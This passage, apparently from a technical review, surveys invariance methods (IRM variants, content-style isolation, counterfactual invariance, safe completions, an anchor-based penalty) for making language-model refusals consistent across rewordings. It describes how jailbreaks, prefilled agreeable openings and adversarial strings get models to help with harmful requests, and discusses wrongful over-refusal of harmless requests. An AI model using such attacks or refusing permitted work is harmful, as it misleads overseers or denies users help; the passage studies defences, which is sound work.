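These results are weaker evidence about IRM's main purpose than they may seem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in six of the seven collections, the domain changes what the images look like but probably gives little information about how an image relates to its label. Only Colored MNIST has a shortcut whose relation to the label is known to change. DomainBed therefore shows that IRM rarely helps with general changes in style. Its Colored MNIST results also show that IRM can remove a shortcut if someone chooses the settings with knowledge of the test.

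### Tests on text

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, extended the Colored MNIST experiment to text by linking punctuation to whether a passage was positive or negative, then reversing the link in the test. Across their experiments, IRMv1 did better when the strength of the shortcut varied more between training environments.

Punctuation is an unusually easy shortcut to isolate. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020), which applied IRM to toxic online comments, points out that Choe and colleagues represented each text as a bag of words, a list of the words and punctuation marks it contains. Whether a comment concerns a particular demographic group is harder to identify from such a list. A role-play wrapper is probably more like the demographic case, since its signs are spread over many words.

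Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when It Works and When It Doesn't*, tested IRM on judging how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the second contradicts the first. They began with artificial data and an artificial shortcut, then put an artificial shortcut into real data, and finally used real data with shortcuts already in it. In the realistic settings, IRM improved only slightly on ERM. Its performance also depended on the random seed, the amount of data, how many examples contained the shortcut, and how well the shortcut predicted the label.

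Guo, Zhang and colleagues found in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM can perform much worse when the shortcut is strongly correlated with the label. This could matter for refusal datasets in which nearly all the requests of one form are harmful.

Grunenwald and colleagues reported larger gains on text. Their findings do not contradict these results, because the researchers trained only a final layer, which limited memorisation, and arranged the environments to expose the shortcut. A developer who trains a whole language model on refusals has neither advantage by default.

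### Proposed repairs

Supporters of IRM can point to proofs that it works under certain conditions. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that it works in the linear case with enough environments. Kamath and colleagues show that, for full IRM, two training environments are almost always enough to identify the predictors that are invariant across the whole range of environments. Their result assumes that the number of possible inputs is finite and that the environments vary along a continuous parameter in a sufficiently regular way. Their corresponding result for IRMv1's weaker condition needs infinitely many environments. It is also unclear what continuous parameter would connect a plain instruction, a French translation and a play scene.

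Other researchers have changed the method:

- **Bayesian IRM** estimates a range of plausible classifiers for each environment, instead of a single best one, and penalises differences between those ranges. Lin and colleagues designed it to reduce overfitting. On images that combined a picture to be classified with a digit that served as the shortcut, it reached 59.3% accuracy, compared with 51.3% for IRMv1 and 39.5% for ERM.
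- **Sparse IRM** starts from a dilemma that Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe: large networks are easier to train, but overfitting in large networks undermines IRM. It restricts how many of the network's parameters the model can use.
- **BLOC-IRM**, from *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023), returns to the original two-level problem and trains the classifiers for the different environments to agree on a single one.
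- **Partial invariance** requires the same classifier only within groups of similar environments. This could suit a policy that allows more in fiction than elsewhere, but each group would contain fewer environments, which makes Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition harder to meet.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes MRI, which requires the average prediction for a given label to be the same in every environment. IRM instead requires this of the average label for a given prediction. On one version of Colored MNIST, the best MRI result had a test loss of 0.29, close to the 0.24 of a model that ignored the shortcut. The best IRMv1 loss was 0.47, and ERM's was 0.73.

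With a simpler optimisation procedure, IRMv1 had a training and test loss of 0.69 on every classification task in the comparison. A model that always gives each of two answers a probability of 50% has the same loss. IRMv1 had evidently satisfied its constraint by learning nothing, as a safety model would if it treated every request alike.

The model in the previous section that judges requests only by form also violates MRI's condition, because its average score for harmful requests is 1.39 among the play scenes and −1.39 among the instructions. IRMv1 and V-REx do not penalise this model.

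Yoshida and Slavakis address the lack of variety among environments. IRMv1 averages the derivative over an environment's examples and then squares it, so positive and negative values can cancel. Yoshida and Slavakis instead square each example's derivative before averaging. They then extrapolate beyond the available environments by giving some environments' penalties a negative weight. If the penalties in two environments are 1 and 3, weights of −1 and 2 give a penalty of 5, as if there were a third environment where the shortcut did even more harm. A simpler version adds the variance of the penalties across environments.

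They tested the simpler version with IRMv1, Bayesian IRM and BLOC-IRM. Colored MNIST and Colored FashionMNIST, which uses pictures of clothes, have artificial colour shortcuts. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs. The table shows test accuracy.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
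| ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| IRMv1, extrapolated | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |
| Bayesian IRM | 66.5% | 75.5% | 76.3% | 56.7% |
| Bayesian IRM, extrapolated | 69.0% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 56.6% |
| BLOC-IRM | 67.2% | 67.3% | 71.3% | 51.2% |
| BLOC-IRM, extrapolated | 67.0% | 70.5% | 71.4% | 53.8% |

Extrapolation raised the average accuracy of all three methods by 0.7 to 1.5 points, but their large advantage over ERM comes entirely from the two datasets with artificial shortcuts. No version of IRM beat ERM on PACS, and the differences on VLCS were small or in ERM's favour. The repairs improve IRM where it already worked, but so far they have done little for the natural images on which it gave no benefit.

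Extrapolation also helped less when the environments were very similar. In a simulation like the cause-and-effect example in the previous section, the stronger version of the method reduced the error in the weights on the causes by 72% for moderately similar environments but only 29% for the most similar pair. Extrapolation also cannot fully prevent the penalty from fading, because the derivative for each example still approaches zero when the model fits that example with near certainty.

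### Do paraphrases make good environments?

None of these experiments used refusals, so we can only infer how well their results transfer. Paraphrases meet some of IRM's assumptions. A developer who generates the rewordings knows which form each request has and can put the same share of harmful requests in every form. If the rewording preserves the intent, the correct decision also stays the same. The developer can also hold out whole forms to choose the penalty weight, though DomainBed suggests that this is an unreliable way to choose it.

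The number of environments is a bigger problem. SORRY-Bench has 21 forms of each request, the original and 20 altered versions. Even in the linear case, 21 environments are enough to rule out shortcuts only if those shortcuts are built from at most 20 features of form. Nobody knows how many such features a language model has, but its hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and slang, translation and role play each change much of the text.

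Kamath and colleagues note that the non-linear failure relies on environments that barely overlap, so that a model can in effect memorise how to behave in each. English instructions, French instructions and ciphers also barely overlap as text, so a large model could recognise each training form and handle it correctly, yet have no general rule for a new one.

Whether IRM does better than ordinary training (ERM) may also depend on whether any shortcut varies between the forms. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* that IRM can have an advantage when the relation between inputs and labels differs a lot between environments. But they report that both methods generalize in a model of selection bias, where environments differ in which examples enter the data.

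If a developer writes every intent in every form, form alone does not predict the correct decision, so ERM already gives the model no reason to rely on it alone. Rewording does not remove other shortcuts. If only the harmful requests mention filing cabinets, that will be true in every form, so IRM will not discard the shortcut. Careful paraphrasing can therefore remove the differences between forms that IRM uses to identify shortcuts.

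A developer could create those differences deliberately, for example by adding harmless requests about filing cabinets to only some environments. But a developer who knows about the shortcut could instead add these requests to all the training data and use ERM, as Xue and colleagues did with refusal triggers.

Ahuja and colleagues suggest checking whether IRM is worth trying by training a separate ERM model on each environment and seeing how much the models disagree. For refusal, this would mean training one model on instructions and another on play scenes, then giving both the same requests. Strong disagreement would suggest that they rely on different shortcuts, which IRM might remove. If they agree, both may be relying on intent, or on a shortcut present in both forms.

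IRM also does not use the fact that paraphrases express the same intent. Its penalty depends on the form of each request, but it would not change if a developer shuffled the record of which French request translates which English one.

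## What can pairs of paraphrases teach, and when does rewording change the request?

A developer who knows which requests share an intent can find failures that error rates don't show. Suppose a model judges the same 100 requests in English and in French and gets 90 right in each language. If it gets the same ten wrong in both, it is consistent but wrong about ten intents. If it gets ten wrong in English and a different ten wrong in French, its decision changes with the language for 20 intents. The error rates are the same in both cases, so a method given only the language of each request may not distinguish them, but comparing the model's decisions on each request and its translation does.

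### Isolating content from style

Causal representation learning tries to recover the hidden factors that produced the data, and some of its methods rely on matched pairs. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) gives an important result about a common way to train image models without labels. The developer alters each picture, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the model to represent both versions the same way. "Content" is whatever the alteration never changes, and "style" is whatever it may change. For refusal, content would be the intent *z*, style the form *c*, and a pair would be a request *x* = *g*(*z*, *c*) and its paraphrase *x*′ = *g*(*z*, *c*′).

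Training a representation Φ only to match within pairs would fail, because a Φ that never changes matches perfectly. This is the same problem as the model that refuses everything. The objective therefore has a second term:

minimise E‖Φ(*x*) − Φ(*x*′)‖² − *H*(Φ(*x*)),

where E is the average over pairs and *H* is entropy, which measures how widely the representations spread out. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that any smooth Φ that minimises this expression depends only on the content and preserves all of it, so the content could in principle be calculated back from Φ(*x*). Their proof makes these assumptions:

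- Content and style together determine the observation, and the observation determines both. The mapping is smooth in both directions.
- Content and style vary continuously, and every combination of them can occur.
- Content is exactly the same in both members of a pair.
- Every style feature changes in some pairs, and can then move to any nearby value.
- Φ has as many dimensions as the content.

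It also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The argument then has three steps.

1. One representation gets the best possible value on both terms. It takes the true content and stretches it so that its values spread evenly over the available range. Content never changes within a pair, so the first term is zero, and an even spread has the highest entropy.
2. Any other minimiser must do equally well on both terms, so it must also match exactly within pairs. If it depended on a style feature anywhere, some of the small changes to that feature would change the representation and make the first term positive. It can therefore depend only on content.
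3. The minimiser must also spread its values evenly. Under the smoothness conditions, a function that does this cannot send two different contents to the same point, so it loses no content.

The theorem requires no labels, and it holds even when content and style are correlated. If 80% of requests written as play scenes are harmful and 20% of those written as plain instructions are, matched pairs can still separate intent from form, provided that every intent could appear in either form. Writing every intent in every form is ideal for matched pairs, though it leaves IRM with little to learn from.

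In a simulation with five content and five style features, the learned representation explained 98% to 100% of the variation in content. It explained 7% of the variation in style when style was independent of content, and 80% when content influenced style. In the latter case, content itself predicts much of the style, so the 80% does not necessarily mean that the method failed.

### Style that never varies becomes content

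When alterations leave some style untouched, a representation can capture that style instead of the content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues showed this with computer-generated pictures, each showing one of seven objects under coloured lights. When they altered the pictures only by taking small crops, the representation captured the background colour perfectly, but a classifier using it identified the object with a score of 0.14, no better than guessing. Crops never change the background colour, so colour counted as content, and it was easier to learn than shape. When the researchers also distorted the colours, the score for the object rose to 1.00.

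Refusal data can have the same gap. The theorem is about isolating what the paraphrases have in common, which includes much more than harm. If every paraphrase is in English, the language counts as content. If every version of a request about stealing documents mentions a filing cabinet, the filing cabinet counts as content too. A representation that satisfied the theorem perfectly would still contain that harmless detail, and a classifier trained on that representation could learn to refuse anything about filing cabinets.

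The opposite mistake is to treat requests with different content as paraphrases. If some "paraphrases" of the request for a play scene about a forged doctor's note drop the words "in full", training treats the difference between writing a usable note and only mentioning one as style, and teaches the model to ignore it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues warn that the choice of alterations implicitly defines what counts as content or style, and they advise particular care in safety-critical uses such as medical imaging.

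Text also fits the assumptions less well than pictures do. Words are discrete, and nobody knows how many dimensions intent has. In further simulations, a representation with too many dimensions encoded style in the spare ones, and one with too few lost some of the content. The assumption that an observation determines its content is also a problem if "intent" means the user's purpose, because two people with different purposes can type the same words.

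### An intent probe for refusal

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Shallow to Deep*, adapted this theory to refusal to address attacks that make a model start its answer as if it had already agreed to help. They trained a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, using Llama 2 7B's hidden states at the end of 100 requests of each kind. The probe was over 98% accurate at that position, but its accuracy fell almost to chance once the answer had an agreeable opening. They conclude that the model loses track of the harmful intent. But the model might instead encode the intent differently at later positions, where the probe wasn't trained. HARC found a strong harm signal during the answers to two kinds of jailbreak, which is some evidence for this explanation.

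Their remedy starts with a better probe, trained to give the same output for a harmful request in its plain form, with an agreeable opening, with an adversarial string, and with part of a harmful answer attached. A second training term separates the outputs for different intents. They prove that such a probe recovers the intent under two main assumptions, that form is independent of intent and that the pairs connect all the forms, directly or through other forms. The proof uses these connections. For example, if the probe gives equal outputs for the plain and agreeable versions, and for the plain and adversarial versions, then the agreeable and adversarial versions also have equal outputs.

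The paper is inconsistent about whether a request's form is independent of its harmfulness. In the appendix, harmless requests get the same agreeable openings as harmful ones, but in the main text only harmful requests get agreeable openings and adversarial strings. If the main text is right, the probe is never trained on harmless requests in those forms, so its training doesn't determine how it would treat them.

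In the second stage, Zhou and colleagues use the probe in reinforcement learning. The model continues an answer that has already started badly, and at each token it pays a penalty of

max(0, similarity between the current intent vector and the original harmful one − τ),

where τ is a threshold. Continuing to give harmful help adds to the penalty, while switching to a refusal is supposed to stop it. This sits awkwardly with the theory. A probe that detected the original intent whatever the model wrote would give the same penalty during a refusal. The reward seems to work because the probe never learned to match harmful requests with refusals, so it partly measures what the answer contains.

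On Llama 3.1 8B, eight kinds of attack succeeded on average 67% of the time after ordinary supervised training and 11% with the new method. They succeeded 16% of the time against a rival defence that uses no causal theory and has the model reflect on its answer as it writes. The training included some of the kinds of attack used in the test. Zhou and colleagues checked mathematics, coding and truthfulness afterwards, but did not report how often the model refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

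### Whether the text causes the label

Many refusal datasets record the form of each request but contain no matched pairs. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, by Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, shows how a developer can train for counterfactual invariance without such pairs, and that the right penalty depends on how the data arose.

For refusal, their causal diagram would have four points: intent, form, request and label. Arrows run from intent and form to the request because both shape its text. If people label existing requests using the developer's policy, another arrow runs from the request to the label. If the developer first orders 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests and writers then compose them, the label comes first, so that arrow is reversed. In either case, a dashed line may connect form and label to show a correlation that comes only from how the developer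 built the dataset.

A model that ignores form leaves a statistical signature in the data:

- If the label causes the text, the model's decisions are independent of form among requests with the same label.
- If the text causes the label, and the dashed line comes from a common cause of form and label, the decisions are independent of form across all requests.
- If the text causes the label, and the dashed line comes from selecting which requests to include, the condition is again independence among requests with the same label. This holds only if form has no real bearing on the label.

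The made-up example below has two datasets of existing requests labelled by people. In the first, the developer happened to collect mostly harmful play scenes and mostly harmless instructions. In the second, half the requests in each form are harmful, but a stricter contractor collected and labelled the play scenes.

| | Uneven selection: instructions | Uneven selection: plays | Uneven labelling: instructions | Uneven labelling: plays |
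|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 20% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Requests labelled "refuse" | 20% | 80% | 50% | 75% |
| Refusals by a model that follows intent | 20% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Its refusals among requests labelled "refuse" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% |

A penalty on differences in the overall refusal rate would be positive for this model in the first dataset, where the rates are 20% and 80%, although the model makes no mistakes. It would be zero in the second dataset. A penalty that compares only requests with the same label would be zero in the first dataset and positive in the second, where it would push the model towards the contractor's strictness.

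Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on BERT, an older language model, with Amazon reviews. In one test, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry information about the rating. Reviewers write to explain their rating, so the label causes the text. With the penalty that matches this causal direction, changing these words altered as few as 1.4% of predictions. The best result with the other penalty was 2.8%, and accuracy fell. On another dataset where the label caused the text, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to changes in wording than using no penalty.

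Both signatures are necessary for invariance but not sufficient, because they describe groups of requests rather than individual ones. A model could refuse the right share of French requests and still refuse the wrong ones. Matched pairs test invariance directly, though Veitch and colleagues note that such pairs are hard to obtain for language.

Even perfect counterfactual invariance can discard useful information. Enthusiasm may lead a reviewer to write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A predictor that must be invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore that extra detail, even though detail helps predict helpfulness in every setting. Similarly, if putting a request into a story changes how much usable information the answer would contain, a model that ignores everything about the story will misjudge some requests.

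### Matching open-ended answers

A language model's answer is text, so a developer also has to decide what it means for two answers to match. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) labelled about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender they mentioned. A pair was "invariant" if the answers should be equivalent, "dependent" if the difference mattered to the answer, and "agnostic" if either was acceptable. In their main experiments, they trained only on the invariant pairs.

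Their simplest method made the model's word probabilities match under both prompts, which penalises even harmless differences, such as a different pronoun. The method did well on tests with fixed choices but much worse on open-ended answers, where the model inserted demographic remarks into otherwise similar text. A model trained on refusal could likewise make the same decision to answer or refuse for every wording of a request and still give answers of very different quality.

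The more successful methods compared the scores that a reward model gave to the answers. But the reward model tended to give an identical answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. The researchers therefore swapped the demographic words in one answer, then scored both answers under the same prompt. If the reward model adds one point to every answer under that prompt, the difference between the two scores stays the same. This method got the best scores for open-ended answers.

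Ordinary reinforcement learning made a small version of Qwen3 more helpful but also more biased, and the new methods slowed the growth in bias without stopping it. A developer who trains refusal with an automatic judge could have the same problem if the judge is more lenient towards stories or less reliable in French.

### When rewording changes the request

All these methods assume that someone can tell which pairs have the same intent. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that an automatic judge found the intent unchanged in 91.9% of paraphrases, 93.8% of translations and 94.1% of versions that mixed languages, but in only 82.4% of indirect framings. If changes in intent were independent across versions, ten paraphrases of a request would all preserve its intent only 43% of the time, and ten indirect framings only 14% of the time.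 A model that judged every intent correctly could then fail a test of group accuracy because some versions were no longer the same request.

Changing the grammar seems less risky. *Mood Matters* (2026) found that the internal representation of harmful intent stayed stable across grammatical forms, although refusal varied. Whether other changes alter the request depends on the details, as the forged doctor's note shows.

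| Change | Same intent | Different intent |
|---|---|---|
| History | Show me the full text of a sick note that a doctor might have signed last year. | When did employers start asking for sick notes? |
| Fiction | A scene in which a clerk reads out a forged note in full | A scene in which a clerk confesses to forging a note |
| Profession | I am a nurse. Write a sick note from a doctor I never saw. | I am a doctor. Write a sick note for the patient I saw today. |
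| Less detail | Write the forged note, but keep it to two lines. | Explain in general terms why people forge sick notes. |

Rewording a request as a question about the past keeps its intent if the answer would still work today. For example, a sick note from last year is as useful to a forger as a current one, but a history of sick notes is not useful. Many past-tense rewordings fall between these two cases because they ask for a method instead of a finished product.

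Two fictional scenes might share most of their words even if only one contains a note that someone could use outside the story. A developer who treats every story as a disguised harmful request would teach the model to refuse crime fiction.

**Profession.** The model could write identical notes for the doctor and the nurse, but the note would be true for only one of them, and the model can't check whether it is true. In this case, the text of the answer is not enough to determine whether the request is harmful.

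**Asking for less detail** changes some requests but not others. A forged note is still a forgery if it is only two lines long. In subjects such as chemistry or computer security, though, the amount of detail can determine whether an answer is dangerous, so asking for a general overview is a different request from asking for instructions.

If a developer pairs the two columns as paraphrases and copies the label "refuse" across, the model learns to refuse harmless requests. Training also needs pairs of prompts that look alike but require different decisions. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes pairs in which both prompts mention the same event, but one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to argue for something harmful. Adding such pairs to the training data sharply reduced wrongful refusals near the boundary.

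Such edits can change more than the developer intended. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) points out that editing one relevant feature of an answer may also change irrelevant ones, such as its use of bullet points. It addresses this in reward models by adding pairs of answers labelled as ties, which teach the model to ignore the irrelevant features.

### When the wording is evidence

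Sometimes only the words around a request show what it means. *Safety for Whom?* gives examples such as "attack" in the analysis of an election campaign, "morphine" in academic chemistry and "liquidate assets" in venture capital. A model that had learned to ignore context as if it were only a wrapper would lose the information that shows these requests are harmless.

Statements about the user are harder to handle, because anybody can make them. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to open a locked filing cabinet, and 50 of them (5%) are thieves. If 60% of the honest people and 30% of the thieves say they have lost their own key, then 15 of the 585 people who say so are thieves, or 2.6%. That is lower than 5%, so the statement is evidence of honesty. But if thieves learn that saying it helps and 90% of them start doing so, then 45 of the 615 people who say it are thieves, or 7.3%, and the statement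 becomes evidence against the user.

The link between wording and purpose can therefore be real but unsafe to rely on. Von Kügelgen and colleagues similarly argue that style may improve predictions on a given task, but that using only content is optimal if style can change adversarially. For refusal, when the possible harm is serious, this favours giving little weight to claims that nobody can check. When the harm is minor, ignoring such claims would mostly inconvenience honest people.

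Current models may not weigh unverifiable claims of authority sensibly. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) tested four small open models on harmless prompts from OR-Bench and found that adding such a claim made them refuse more often. The effect was much weaker in German than in French, which suggests that the models were reacting partly to wording.

### Judging the answer

OpenAI avoided some of these problems in the safe-completion training it used for GPT-5 in 2025 by judging how much harm an answer would do. Its policy on illegal activity used to depend on whether a prompt sought instructions for wrongdoing, but now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. If a user asks how car thieves work, the model can give a broad overview of well-known methods but not a usable procedure.

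Yuan and colleagues first train the model on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. They then use reinforcement learning with a reward equal to helpfulness multiplied by safety, which favours partial help over a bare refusal. Suppose full dangerous instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a safe overview scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a risk or suggesting a lawful alternative, so the model can get a good reward even when it must refuse.

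OpenAI compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training and compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated answers to 2,000 real prompts about illegal activity.

| | Refusal-trained test model | Safe-completion test model | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
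| Rated more helpful than the other model's answer | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The first two columns are better evidence about the training method, because o3 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways. Safe-completion training also made the models' failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

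In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. The reward models take both the prompt and the answer as input, so the method does not remove every influence of wording.

Users have reason to prefer partial help. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants rated direct refusals far below full compliance, and explaining the refusal closed only part of the gap. *FalseReject* (2025) takes a related approach to ambiguous requests, in which the model distinguishes the safe reading from the unsafe one and then answers the safe one in full.

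### The case for judging intent

A general answer is not always a safe one. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, built 115 sets of prompts about tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses, which they call dual-use. Each set has a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. They use "intent" to mean the user's purpose. Across 20 models, this is how the answers to ambiguous prompts turned out:

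| Type of answer | Share of answers | Share of that type judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General discussion of the original request | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54.2% | 18.7% |
| Direct answer | 21.6% | 52.1% |

General answers could still reveal a useful mechanism or weak point. The comparison does not prove that changing the task makes an answer safer, because the models may have chosen general answers for the riskiest prompts. The automatic grader was also less reliable on ambiguous prompts, where its harm ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3. Individual people differed from the others' average by 0.56.

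These results give some support to refusing users who announce a harmful purpose, as OpenAI's policy requires, since even a vague answer may help them. A judge that assessed only the answer would treat these users like anyone else. Judging purpose is less reliable against careful attackers, who will not announce it. The model then has to infer their purpose from wording, as o3 did with the two pyrotechnics prompts.

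The two approaches are closer if intent means what the user would obtain. Judging the answer is then a direct way to judge intent, and the user's purpose matters only when they reveal it or when the same text can be honest or fraudulent, as with the doctor's note.

Models trained to give safe completions still need to be consistent across wordings. When Uppaal and colleagues compared the ambiguous prompts with their paraphrases, the average model was safe on every version in 53% of sets, unsafe on every version in 21%, and inconsistent in 25%. Training for invariance could address the inconsistent sets, but not those where the model is unsafe on every version, because its behavior there is already invariant. GPT-5.4, which has had safe-completion training, was among the inconsistent models. Uppaal and colleagues scored each answer's usefulness from 0 to 1, counting unsafe answers as 0, and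 GPT-5.4's scores varied by an average of 0.27 within a set of paraphrases. Among its safe answers alone, the variation was only 0.08, so most of the variation came from small changes in wording that switched its answer from safe to unsafe.

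## What happened when an invariance penalty was added to safety training?

If several prompts express the same intent, a developer can compare the rewards a model earns on them and penalise the differences. Wang and colleagues tried this in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They first added V-REx, a penalty on unequal errors across environments, to a language model's safety training, but this made the model's refusals less reliable. They then replaced it with their own penalty, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), which made refusals much more reliable.

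### How equalising errors can make a model worse

The risk of a form is the negative of the average reward, so a lower risk is better. Suppose a request has two forms with risks *R*₁ and *R*₂, and the model does better on the first. Let *G* be the gap, *R*₂ − *R*₁. The variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference, so V-REx minimises

(*R*₁ + *R*₂)/2 + λ*G*²/4.

Now let *R*₁ rise by a tiny amount ε. The average rises by ε/2, but the gap shrinks by ε, which reduces the penalty by λ*G*ε/2. The total changes by

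(ε/2)(1 − λ*G*).

If λ*G* is greater than 1, this change is negative, so training can lower the total by making the model worse at the form it handles better. For *R*₂, the same calculation gives (ε/2)(1 + λ*G*), which is always positive, so training pushes the model to improve on the worse form.

With a gap of 0.4, the tipping point is λ = 1/0.4 = 2.5.

| λ | Push on the better form | Push on the worse form |
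|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 towards lower risk | 0.5 towards lower risk |
| 1 | 0.3 towards lower risk | 0.7 towards lower risk |
| 2.5 | None | 1.0 towards lower risk |
| 5 | 0.5 towards higher risk | 1.5 towards lower risk |

The damage is limited, because training raises the risk on the better form only while the gap between the two risks is above 1/λ, and lowers it once the gap is smaller. Suppose the risks are 0.1 and 0.5, λ is 5, and the model cannot improve on the worse form. The lower risk would then rise to 0.3 and stop.

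In a real model, both forms depend on the same weights, and a change that helps with both still lowers the total. Wang and colleagues prove that, above the threshold, some small change will generally also lower the total while making the better form worse. One formula in the paper's main text has the wrong sign, but the proof in the appendix gives the threshold derived here. The proof does not show that training will make such a change.

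They expect the problem to be serious in safety training because some rewards are more trustworthy than others. A program can check the answer to a multiple-choice question, but an open-ended answer needs a judge, usually another language model, which can make mistakes or be fooled. A model may therefore learn the checkable forms well while its scores on the open-ended ones stay low or erratic. V-REx treats both kinds of reward alike, so it can close the gap by lowering the model's scores on the checkable forms.

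### How AIR works

AIR uses the checkable prompts, called anchors, as a fixed standard for the open-ended ones. Its penalty is

λ × the sum of (*R*_open − *R*_anchor)² over the open-ended forms,

with a "stop-gradient" on *R*_anchor. This means that, when the training program works out how to change the weights, it treats the anchor's risk as a constant. The penalty then gives no credit for making the anchor worse. Training can still damage performance on the anchors indirectly, since a change meant for the open-ended prompts may affect them too.

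A language model's answers are sampled text, so the program cannot simply differentiate the reward. It uses a policy gradient instead, which makes each sampled answer more or less probable in proportion to a weight. Wang and colleagues added AIR to a method of this kind called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose an intent and collect a group of prompts that express it, including both anchors and open-ended versions.
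2. Sample three answers to each prompt and give each one a reward.
3. Calculate each answer's GRPO advantage, which is its reward minus the average for that prompt, divided by the standard deviation.
4. For each open-ended prompt, subtract its average reward from the average for the anchors. Call the result Δ.
5. Use the advantage as the weight for each answer, and for open-ended answers add λ × Δ × the answer's reward.

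Answers in the required format earn 1.25 points, and others lose 1. On open-ended safety prompts, an unsafe answer also loses 1 point, a safe one earns another 1.25, and a safe and constructive one earns another 2.5. Suppose the anchors for the forged doctor's note average 3 points, and the model gives three correctly formatted answers to an open-ended version: one plain refusal worth 2.5 points and two unsafe answers worth 0.25 each. These answers average 1 point, so Δ is 2. GRPO gives the refusal an advantage of 1.41 and each unsafe answer −0.71. With the λ of 0.0008 that Wang and colleagues used, AIR adds 0.004 to the refusal's weight and 0.0004 to each unsafe answer's.

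Unlike the IRM penalty, AIR uses the record of which prompts share an intent, because it calculates Δ separately for each group.

### Results on refusal

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, for 3,000 steps on a mixture of safety prompts, moral dilemmas and school mathematics. The safety prompts again came from AdvBench. Every method, including plain GRPO, V-REx and AIR, used the same groups of prompts. During training, a frozen copy of Qwen checked the open-ended safety answers for ten kinds of harm, including fraud and self-harm. GPT-4.1 judged the answers in the final tests, which makes it less likely that a model scored well only by exploiting quirks of its training judge.

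The two tests are the same ones used on the released models. The in-distribution prompts resembled the training prompts, and the out-of-distribution prompts came from different models and procedures. The table gives the safety results, and its last column shows the group accuracy expected if errors were independent. That calculation assumes ten versions per group in distribution, as before, and four out of distribution, the smallest number that fits the released models' scores.

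| Test | Training | Prompts right | Groups entirely right | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | GRPO | 96.92% | 71.15% | 73% |
| | GRPO with V-REx | 82.15% | 35.40% | 14% |
| | GRPO with AIR | 98.46% | 84.62% | 86% |
| Out of distribution | GRPO | 73.04% | 13.73% | 28% |
| | GRPO with V-REx | 62.25% | 8.82% | 15% |
| | GRPO with AIR | 88.24% | 60.78% | 61% |

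The model trained with plain GRPO had learned the forms in its training data but not a rule that carried over to new forms. AIR closed much of that gap, and its out-of-distribution score was more than twice that of the best commercial model tested. V-REx lowered accuracy in both tests, on single prompts and on groups.

AIR's group accuracy is almost exactly what we would expect from its accuracy on single prompts if its errors were independent. Its gain in consistency can therefore be explained by the model getting more prompts right, without any greater tendency to treat versions of a request alike. Out of distribution, plain GRPO's group accuracy was lower than we would expect from independent errors, which suggests that it failed on particular forms across many intents. A model that always failed on one form out of four would get 75% of prompts right but no complete groups. AIR may have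 helped mainly by fixing one or two such forms.

In the paper's headline result, AIR improved group accuracy over plain GRPO by 12.71 percentage points in distribution and 33.49 points out of distribution, averaged over safety, moral reasoning and mathematics. The gains on safety alone were 13.47 and 47.05 points. Results were similar with GSPO, a related training method, where AIR raised out-of-distribution safety group accuracy from 16.67% to 63.73%, while V-REx lowered it to 12.75%.

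V-REx lowered group accuracy far less in mathematics than in moral reasoning. In distribution, it fell from 64.60% to 60.71% in mathematics and from 34.31% to 7.15% in moral reasoning. Wang and colleagues note that a program can check most mathematics answers in any form, so the rewards there are about equally reliable across forms. The smaller drop in mathematics fits their explanation of why V-REx fails, although the two domains differ in many other ways.

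### Did V-REx get a fair trial?

Wang and colleagues tried a range of coefficients for AIR and found the best balance at about 0.0008 to 0.001. They do not state the coefficient they used for V-REx or report a similar search, so that coefficient may have been badly set.

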